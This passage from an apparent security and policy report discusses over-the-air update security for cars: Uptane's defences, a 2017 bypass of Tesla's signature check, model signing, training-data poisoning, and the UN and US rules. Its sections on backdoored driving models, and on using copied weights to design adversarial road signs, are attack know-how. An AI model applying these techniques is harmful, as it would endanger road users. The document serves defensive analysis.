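| The same supplier keys and control of both repositories | Run malicious software on that supplier's control units |

Some control units are too slow, or have too little memory, to check everything, so they may do a partial check, which covers only the time and the Director's Targets list. The computer that downloads updates for the car must do the full check, which compares the lists from both repositories. A unit that does only the partial check has no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air, so the guide recommends that owners take affected cars to a dealer. A computer that can run a driving network should be powerful enough for the full check.

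Under the guide's test procedure, carmakers add new files to the Image repository before trying them on reserved test vehicles. The files therefore have valid signatures before they are tested, so an intruder who controlled the Director could send an untested model to the whole fleet. A carmaker could prevent this by signing test versions with a key that only its test vehicles accept.

### Old, frozen and mixed updates

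An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to misuse files that the carmaker really signed.

In a rollback attack, the car receives an old version with a known flaw. Every signed list has a version number, so a car that has accepted list 61 will reject list 60. An intruder in the Director could get around this by signing a list 62 that names an old file. Uptane therefore recommends that each file also have a release counter in the Image repository's offline-signed list. A car running a file with counter 12 will reject one with counter 11.

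In a freeze attack, someone between the car and the server keeps sending the last valid list, so that the car appears to be up to date. Expiry dates limit how long this works. If the Director's lists expire after a day, as the guide suggests, the car will reject the old list the next day and can report a possible attack. The car needs a reliable clock to check expiry dates, and the guide advises against getting the time from GPS because civilian signals are easy to fake.

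Mixed updates combine genuine files that don't belong together. For example, if a car with Tesla's patented design received a new driving network but kept the old trigger classifiers, it might upload the wrong clips. The Snapshot record helps prevent this, because the car rejects any list whose version doesn't match the one in the record. But an intruder with all the Director's online keys could sign a new Snapshot for a harmful combination.

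### Who uses Uptane

The Uptane project says several major carmakers have adopted its framework, but it names none of them and calls the industry "legendarily secretive". It does say that Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source platform that carmakers support, includes the framework, as does update software from the suppliers Airbiquity and HERE. According to Autocar Professional's *Here Technologies joins Uptane Alliance for secure OTA*, every installation of HERE's OTA Connect, which carmakers use to update vehicles on the road, includes Uptane.

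This is good evidence that the framework is in commercial use, but it doesn't show which cars use the framework. None of these sources links it to Tesla, Rivian or Volkswagen. Uptane's list also includes an update system whose client software has the Uptane checks removed, so a supplier's claim of compatibility doesn't prove that a car compares both repositories.

### How researchers got past Tesla's signature check

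A signature check does not help if an attacker can install a file without passing it. In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab installed its own software on a Tesla's gateway, a computer that connects parts of the car's internal network. Tesla responded by adding a signature check. *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how the lab installed files without passing this check in 2017.

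The researchers found no practical weakness in the cryptography. One part of the gateway's software verified an update and then gave it the filename from which the computer starts. Another part, which handled ordinary files, was supposed to refuse that name. However, two pieces of software interpreted filenames slightly differently, so the researchers could replace the verified file with an unverified one. The gateway did not check the signature again when it started, so it ran their code.

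They also gained full control of the Autopilot computer through an update program that accepted some commands without authentication. The whole attack worked remotely and began with a flaw in the car's web browser, which Tesla fixed quickly. The attack targeted 2017 software versions, so it is not evidence about Tesla's current cars.

Checking the file again at start-up would have blocked the unverified gateway software. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly recommends checking a model's signature right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

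### Why a poisoned model gets a valid signature

Uptane protects the delivery of software. Its standard explicitly excludes from its scope malicious software inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software. If a model with a backdoor passes its tests, three administrators will sign it, the Director will assign it to every car, and each car will run the full check and install it.

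The signature proves that the administrators approved this exact file, but CoSAI notes that it does not guarantee the model's performance or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. CoSAI therefore recommends signing further claims about the model. A carmaker might sign a provenance claim stating which dataset and program it used to train the model, or a property claim giving the model's score on a particular test. A signature on a claim shows who made it and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim could still be false.

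### Signing everything that goes into a model

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how to list the fingerprint of every file and put one signature on the whole list. The signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs a model's weights but not the surrounding code and settings. In a car, for example, a settings file might specify how confident the network must be before the car brakes for a pedestrian. An attacker who raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could make the car dangerous without changing the weights. Signing and checking the entire release prevents this attack.

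The records should begin with the data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signing the original training data, having whoever changes it sign each revision, and keeping the history in an append-only ledger. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes signatures that can be traced back to the sensor that recorded the data.

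Linking those records to the finished model is harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current approaches cannot do this efficiently with cryptography, and that checking only the model may miss poisoned data. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS in June 2025, it did not yet have standard fields for training-data sources. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes signed datasets and trusted provenance for training as future steps. A draft by Sharif for the Internet Engineering Task Force covers signed records of data and weights, but it is an individual proposal, not a standard.

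A carmaker can still build its own chain of records. Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos (2024), in *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains*, propose a system called Scudo, which combines Uptane with in-toto, a framework for recording each step in making software. Applied to a driving model, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Input | Output | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Clips signed by cars | Approved clips | Upload service |
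| Label | Approved clips | Labels | Labelling company |
| Train | The same clips and labels, and the training program | Full model | Training server |
| Compress | Full model and settings | Model for the car | Release team |

A verifier checks that the right party signed each step and that every input has the same fingerprint as the earlier step's output. This would expose clips deleted between labelling and training, but not false labels that the labelling company added. A compromised training server could also sign a false account of what it did, unless attestation shows which program it ran.

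Cars would not have to download this entire history. In Scudo, separate servers check the records and send the car short signed summaries, which protects the car as long as at least one server is honest. Moore and colleagues found that this added 0.21 seconds to an update, and that the signed records made up about 0.5% of the data sent. They tested it with ordinary software on Toradex embedded devices, not in cars. The summaries for a model need not be much longer, even though its training history would be.

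Cars often run a smaller version of the model that the carmaker trained, and a signature on the original doesn't prove that the smaller version came from it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined this problem in 198 popular collections of language-model files. The models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save space. None of the collections recorded all the information needed to verify the files by repeating the quantization.

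In a trial on four of the collections, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the main format tested from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found that a carefully targeted change could escape a statistical comparison, so a nearly identical reproduction isn't enough.

This problem should be easier for carmakers because they can record their own settings. A second team could then repeat the quantization on another computer and compare fingerprints. Distillation, which Rivian uses, would be harder to repeat exactly because it involves training another model.

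### The Jeep update of October 2025

An update can cause harm without an attacker. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners soon reported that their cars had suddenly lost power while they were driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Cars.com).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer FCA US filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, confirms that the update could cause incomplete communication between the telematics unit and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor could then reset, and the car would lose drive power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 Wranglers from model years 2023 to 2025.

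By 14 October, the regulator had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US opened an investigation that day and decided two days later that the cars had a safety defect. The company knew of no crashes or injuries as of 15 October. It changed a policy on its back-end system as a temporary fix while it worked on a permanent one.

The defect was in software for the telematics unit, yet it affected the hybrid drive. The recall report contains no evidence of tampering, and no signature check would have stopped the update. Uptane requires the Director to take account of conflicts between files, but the Director can only do this for conflicts that engineers have already found.

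### Releasing to 1% of the fleet first

In a staged release, a carmaker sends an update to a small group of cars and waits before sending it to the rest. Uptane's Director suits this well because it already chooses files for each car separately.

Suppose a carmaker with two million cars releases a new model to 1% of them first, or 20,000 cars. If the model causes a fault once per 1,000 car-days, this group will have about 20 faults on the first day. Releasing it to every car at once would cause about 2,000. Some faults would happen with the old model too, so engineers should compare the group with similar cars still running the old model. If the old model causes 20 faults a day in 20,000 cars and the new one causes 40, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

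Rarer faults take longer to find. A common rule of thumb is that, if no faults appear in N car-days, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ N

faults per car-day. Two days without a fault in 20,000 cars give 40,000 car-days. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 13,000, which would mean 150 faults a day in the whole fleet. Another five fault-free days in 200,000 cars would add a million car-days and reduce that upper limit to about six a day. The test cars should come from the whole fleet at random, since a group from one sunny region would reveal little about driving in snow.

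The Jeep figures suggest that carmakers shouldn't wait for owners to complain. One percent of the recalled cars is about 242. If their owners had complained at the same rate as the others, the regulator would have received only about two complaints in the first four days. Automatic reports of processor resets would have given a much clearer warning.

Like shadow mode, a staged release would not reveal a backdoor that nobody triggers. The backdoor would cause no faults in the first 20,000 cars or, later, in all two million. An attacker who owned one of the carmaker's cars could wait until the release appeared complete before putting the trigger beside a road.

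### The cost of waiting

Staging also delays updates that make cars safer. Suppose a new model would prevent one crash per 10 million car-days. In a fleet of two million, that is 0.2 crashes a day. If the carmaker releases it to 1% of cars for two days, then to 10% for five days, the delay costs about

0.2 × (0.99 × 2 + 0.90 × 5) ≈ 1.3 crashes

Suppose 2% of releases have a serious fault that occurs once per 1,000 car-days and causes a crash one time in 100. Without staging, such a release would cause about 20 crashes on the first day. Averaged over all releases, that is 0.4 crashes per release. A one-day trial on 1% of cars would prevent nearly all of these, while the delay would lead to about 0.2 crashes. Continuing the trial for the full week would be worthwhile only if it caught enough of the rarer faults to outweigh the crashes from the longer delay.

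These rates are invented, and a carmaker would have to estimate its own for each release. An urgent fix for a known danger may justify shortening the trial to a few hours, while a change that makes the ride smoother can wait for weeks. Even a short delay may be too long if someone is already using a security flaw to attack cars.

### Going back to an earlier model

If a release proves harmful, the carmaker may want to reinstall the previous version. This conflicts with protection against rollback attacks, because cars are supposed to reject older files. Uptane's guide recommends raising the release counter only when cars must never return to an earlier version, such as one with a security flaw. To reinstall such a version anyway, administrators must use their offline keys to sign it again with a higher counter.

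Signing an emergency release is slower than letting the Director choose any earlier file, but an intruder who controlled the Director could then choose one too. The carmaker can save time by deciding in advance who will sign the release and by practising the process. Some cars will still run the harmful version until they next connect.

Returning to the previous model might not remove a backdoor. If poisoned clips entered the training data in March and the carmaker discovers them in September, every model trained since March may have the backdoor. The carmaker could use provenance records to find the last model trained without those clips, but that model might lack six months of safety improvements. Until it could train a clean replacement, the carmaker would have to choose between that model and a newer one with a known backdoor. If the backdoor affected only one feature, switching that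 feature off might be safer than running either model with it on.

### Copying the model from a car

A signature doesn't keep a model secret. The car needs a usable copy of the weights to drive, so someone with full control of its computer can usually copy them. Nie and colleagues gained that level of control over Tesla's Autopilot computer remotely in 2017. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin demonstrated an attack that required physical access to a later Autopilot computer. They briefly disturbed its supply voltage, which gave them full control and let them extract code and data.

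With a copy, an attacker can test thousands of sticker designs on a computer without driving past a single sign. The copy also makes the search more efficient. For each pixel, the attacker can calculate how a small change would affect the model's score:

change in score ≈ gradient × change in pixel

The attacker uses the weights to compute a gradient for each pixel. If the gradient is positive for the answer "80", brightening that pixel makes the answer more likely. Without the weights, the attacker would have to estimate the effect by trying many changes and watching the results.

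A copied model could also help an attacker poison the training data. If the car also held trigger classifiers, as in Tesla's patented design, the attacker could copy those too, run photographs of a planned roadside scene through them and the driving network, and adjust the scene until its score passed the upload threshold. After the next release, they could copy the new model and test whether it contained the backdoor. They could also find the moments when the backdoor's trigger would do the most damage, as Kalra and colleagues did in their racing game. Nobody is known to have used a copied driving model in these ways.

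Copying the model does not let an attacker change it in other cars, because the keys that sign updates are not in the car. Encrypting the stored weights makes copying harder, especially if the decryption key stays inside a security chip, but the weights must be readable while the network runs. A carmaker should therefore assume that a determined attacker can get a copy, and give one to the people who test its defences. Independent researchers could also use a copy to look for backdoors that the carmaker missed.

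## What vehicle security laws require of servers and updates

Uptane and staged model releases are optional, but carmakers must meet the security laws of each market. United Nations regulations, which the EU and Britain apply, require carmakers to manage security through a process that authorities audit. A 2025 US Department of Commerce rule instead bans certain software and hardware from companies linked to China or Russia.

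### Certifying the carmaker and approving the car

Under the UN system, a national authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of this approval. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

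*UN Regulation No. 155* (current text, 2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the carmaker to hold a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities through which it finds and treats risks. The carmaker documents the system, signs a declaration that the processes are in place, and demonstrates them to the authority. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer meets the requirements.

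For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must also assess and protect against the risks, including those from external systems the car communicates with. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to see whether the carmaker has implemented the measures it documented. It tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on the highest risks.

Suppose a carmaker documents 60 measures, three of which don't work, and the authority tests 12 at random. The chance that it tests at least one of the three is

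1 − (48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58) ≈ 0.49

Focusing on high risks improves these odds where a failure would do the most harm, but the sample can't include a measure the carmaker never documented.

The carmaker's duties continue until the last car of the type is off the road. The carmaker must continually monitor for attacks and weaknesses and be able to detect them from the cars' data and logs. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the carmaker's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

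### The threats in Annex 5

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every risk assessment must consider, along with measures against them. The table shows the threats most relevant to a training pipeline, with examples that are not from the annex.

| Threat | Measure | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff abuse their access to a back-end server | Controls that minimise insider attacks | An engineer deletes clips of cyclists at night |
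| Outsiders get into a server over the internet | Controls that minimise unauthorised access | An intruder logs in with a default password |
| Someone shares data unintentionally, for instance through an administrator's error | Controls that prevent data breaches | A diagnostic function exposes storage keys |
| An attacker compromises the over-the-air update procedure | Secure update procedures | An intruder replaces a model on the release server |
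| An attacker changes software before the update process, which itself works correctly | Secure update procedures | A labelling contractor poisons the training data |
| An attacker compromises the software provider's keys | Secure storage of keys | A thief signs a malicious model |

The measures are very general. A carmaker might present either Uptane's two repositories or a single signing key as its secure update procedure, and the authority would have to judge whether that was enough.

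It is also unclear how much of the training process the annex covers. Its section on servers covers those "related to vehicles in the field". That clearly includes a server that unlocks cars, but may not include computers that train models and never contact a car. The annex also lists Sybil attacks, but it defines them as fake vehicles deceiving a real car, not sending false data to a server.

It is easier to tell how the rules apply to outside companies. The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers, which would include a labelling contractor and a cloud provider, even one with its own safeguards.

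### Tracking software versions under Regulation 156

A carmaker can change a car's behaviour years after the authority approved the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) therefore requires a second management system, for software updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, says the aim is to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval. The software company itemis points out that the regulation also covers updates that a workshop installs by cable.

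The main tool is an identification number called the RXSWIN, which links software to the UN regulation that governs a particular system. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the number for steering software begins with RX79. The rest identifies the carmaker's version of that software, according to the testing company UL. The carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions a number covers. For every update, it must also decide whether the change affects the existing approval or requires an extension.

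For example, a new lane-keeping model that steers more sharply might affect the steering approval, so the carmaker would have to assess it against Regulation 79. If the model no longer matched what the authority had approved, the carmaker would need an extension of the approval. A new radio menu would not normally affect that approval.

Both regulations are still changing. *UN Regulation No. 156*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a May 2026 proposal by France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain to amend both. Carmakers may also have to adapt their update systems to the 01 series, a newer version of Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

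### The American ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers

The US rule comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule's three prohibitions, summarised in BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, apply to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) but not to cars already on the road.

| Prohibition | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Companies linked to China or Russia may not sell connected vehicles that contain the connectivity hardware or software the rule covers, or automated-driving software | Model year 2027 |
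| No company may import or sell cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from such companies | Model year 2027 |
| No company may import connectivity hardware from such companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

BIS gives its reasons in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the final rule with its replies to public comments. BIS argues that Chinese and Russian law can force companies to hand over data from cars or give the state remote access to the cars. It adds that Chinese rules require companies to report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, which could let the state collect flaws to exploit.

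eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), a continuously updated online version of the regulation, defines connectivity systems as those that handle radio communication above 450 MHz. This includes mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections but not parts used only for cameras, radar, lidar or receiving satellite navigation signals. An automated driving system is one that can perform the entire driving task. BIS takes this to mean Level 3 and above on the industry's scale, at which the car drives itself at least under some conditions. Driver assistance that a person must constantly supervise falls outside the definition, although carmakers also use fleet data to train it.

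For automated driving, the rule restricts only software. It sets no minimum amount of prohibited software, so a single prohibited component makes the whole package prohibited. It exempts components from before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or changes them after that date. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) gives that date as the start of the software ban, but under the regulation the ban depends on the car's model year.

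### Cloud training and model weights

During the consultation, a commenter asked BIS to require domestic or allied suppliers for the cloud infrastructure used for automated driving. BIS replied that cloud infrastructure was outside the rule, though it might consider the subject later. The rule therefore does not restrict where a carmaker trains its models or whose computers it rents.

The regulation does not mention model weights. It covers software that a car's main processors run to enable connectivity or automated driving, which probably includes a trained network in a Level 3 car. BIS also seems to treat neural networks as software. It says a network does not qualify for the open-source software exemption if its developers withhold any source code or training data. A Chinese driving model with public weights but secret training data would therefore probably be illegal in a new Level 3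 car.

The same model might be legal on a carmaker's servers. If the carmaker used it only to label clips, as Rivian does with its own large models, no car would run it, but its mistakes could still reach the whole fleet through the labels. It is less clear whether the carmaker could legally distill the Chinese model into a smaller one for its cars, or hire a Chinese company to label clips by hand, because either might count as Chinese involvement in developing the software. Carmakers can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a planned transaction.

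A carmaker must submit a declaration of compliance at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. It must be able to produce records that identify the author, time, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. A software update alone does not require a new declaration, so a carmaker could deliver a new machine-learning model every month for a year under one declaration, unless it discovered an error about where the software came from.

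### Exceptions and proposals in 2026

Ford's Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV built in China and sold in the United States, shows how broadly the rule can apply. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the car's software comes from the United States but that a factory in China installs it, so Ford needs permission to continue importing the car. Ford was likely to start importing the 2027 model in January. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) lists Ford in December among the carmakers that have asked for authorisation. BIS does not publish these decisions, so the result may not become public.

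BIS has also created broader exceptions. On 18 June 2026 it issued *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026), which permits certain limited uses without an individual application, and set up a programme for trusted suppliers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating a “Trusted Supplier” Program* (2026) suggests that the programme could significantly change how carmakers and suppliers comply.

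Congress may tighten the restrictions. Proposed legislation includes limits on Chinese ownership that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*).

### The Oslo test of a Chinese bus

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined the danger that such bans are meant to prevent. It tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The tests took place inside a mountain, which blocked outside signals.

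Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, which Yutong could reach through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable, but did not report that Yutong had ever done so. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so the bus could not transmit their images.

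Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems (electrive, *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, 2025). The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that these affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). It also said that it stores data from EU vehicles on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt.

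These replies don't fully settle the matter. A bus without power stops even if nobody can access its steering. Ruter was asking what Yutong's access would allow, and the promise to ask for approval only describes how Yutong behaves. The location of the data doesn't affect the answer either, since a server in Frankfurt can carry out an instruction sent from anywhere.

However, the test provides little evidence that Chinese buses are more dangerous than others. The VDL bus was safer in this respect because it could not receive over-the-air updates. A fairer comparison would have used a European bus that could. Tesla and Rivian can also change the software in their customers' vehicles remotely, and the Jeep update accidentally cut power in moving cars. A manufacturer's country of origin does affect who might order it to misuse its access.

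Ruter also found that outsiders might have been able to interfere. Its experts reported flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider fixed them. Ruter is adding firewalls and a delay so that it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. This is fairly easy because the critical systems have only one connection to the outside. Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be harder to secure because their systems are more integrated.

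The American rule would not apply to a city bus, which weighs far more than the rule's limit. BIS considered the risk from heavier vehicles just as serious and announced in January 2025 that it would propose a separate rule for them.

### A poisoned model under both approaches

Suppose an employee of a labelling company adds 1,000 poisoned clips to a carmaker's training data in March. The model passes every test, three administrators sign it, and the fleet installs it in May, before anyone has shown a car the trigger planted in the clips.

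The threat in Regulation 155 that is closest to model poisoning is an attacker changing software before it enters an update process that itself works properly. A poisoned model fits this description if changing the software includes changing the data used to train it. But the measure in Annex 5 is a secure update procedure, and in this case that procedure worked as intended and delivered the backdoor to every car.

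The regulation partly addresses this. If a listed measure is not sufficient, the carmaker must find another, and its risk assessment must cover any other relevant risk. A carmaker that identified data poisoning as a risk would therefore have to protect against it, which might mean auditing labels or scanning the finished model, and test the protection. If the carmaker left poisoning out of its assessment, no one would have to look for the backdoor unless the authority noticed the omission and insisted.

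The duty to monitor cars would help only after someone used the trigger, because until then the model would look normal in the logs. If twenty cars misread the same sign, the carmaker might notice the pattern and would have to respond.

Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to decide whether the new model affects the car's approval. A backdoored model could meet every approved requirement in ordinary driving, so this assessment would give the carmaker no reason to look for a trigger. If the backdoor were discovered later, the version number would show which cars had received the model.

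The American rule does not require a search either. If the labelling company were American, the carmaker could truthfully declare that no Chinese or Russian company had developed the software. If the labelling company were Chinese, the rule might prohibit the model, but it would do so even if the model were clean.

### The EU's AI Act and newer standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. But Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws from most of the act, including the EU's regulation on the type approval of motor vehicles. The act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further vehicle rules. Article 15 therefore does not directly bind the maker of a type-approved car, but future vehicle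 rules could impose a similar duty.

*ISO/PAS 8800*, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers training data in more detail. It calls for developers to set requirements for their datasets, check the data against them, and maintain the data over time. These checks could expose some attacks. If a carmaker required 50,000 clips of cyclists at night and an intruder had deleted half of them, the dataset would fail the check. But the check would probably miss 1,000 poisoned clips in a dataset that met all its requirements. The specification is voluntary and deals mainly with errors and shortcomings rather than attacks.

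The UN's newer rules on automated driving, as drafted in early 2026, would require carmakers to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), monitor the system in traffic and report on its safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a UN working group reviewed the cybersecurity and software requirements of the planned global regulation in April. A safety case would give an authority a good opportunity to ask how the carmaker knows that nobody tampered with the training data, though whether it asked would depend on its expertise.

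### Certificates that may prove little

The best argument for the UN approach is that it applies to all carmakers, wherever they are based, and covers servers, staff and suppliers as well as cars. It does not prescribe particular technology, so carmakers can account for new threats such as data poisoning without waiting for a new law.

Critics can reply that this flexibility lets a carmaker pass by producing good documents. The carmaker writes the risk assessment, chooses the measures and carries out much of the testing. A certificate can also last through 36 monthly model releases. The Volkswagen exposure supports this criticism. Annex 5 lists data breaches caused by administrators' errors, yet CARIAD's storage was still open in November 2024, more than four months after the regulation began to apply to all new vehicles in the EU. This failure shows that listing a threat is not enough to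 stop it, but it doesn't show that the regulation is useless, since nobody knows how many other failures it prevented.

National authorities may also differ in how strict they are, and a carmaker could apply to the most lenient. To limit this, the regulation requires each authority to upload its methods and criteria to a shared database before it first grants an approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment.

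### Bans that miss domestic failures

A management system offers little protection if the carmaker is the attacker, or if a government forces it to become one. Annex 5 mentions dishonest staff but not a dishonest manufacturer, and such a manufacturer would be assessing the risk from its own conduct. A ban on certain suppliers addresses this danger without relying on anyone to find malicious code among millions of lines.

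But the ban would not have prevented the most serious failures in American and European systems, because none of them depended on a Chinese or Russian supplier. Tesla's Mothership accepted commands for any car, CARIAD exposed its own passwords, and Jeep's update disabled cars without any attacker. A carmaker could comply fully with the rule and still leave its training data open to anyone with a stolen password.

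The ban also has drawbacks. Replacing a supplier takes time, and rushed replacements may contain new flaws. CTA, an American trade association for consumer technology, warned in its comments on the draft rule that some importers might not have enough time to check their supply chains and find alternatives. Ma, writing in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents Ford's application as evidence that the rule harms American carmakers, and quotes Reuters on a "complex and opaque licensing process". The newspaper has an obvious interest in this argument, but Ford's need for permission to import software written in the United States supports it.

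When a carmaker applies for an exception, BIS will consider both Regulation 155 and ISO 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the two correspond closely. BIS decided that following ISO 21434 was not enough by itself to remove the risk from a Chinese or Russian supplier. It may also require outside audits, extra reporting and controls on how a company is run. Its guidance suggests that applicants submit their security standards for managing cloud systems. BIS could therefore make protecting training data a condition of a particular exception, even though the rule itself does not cover the cloud.
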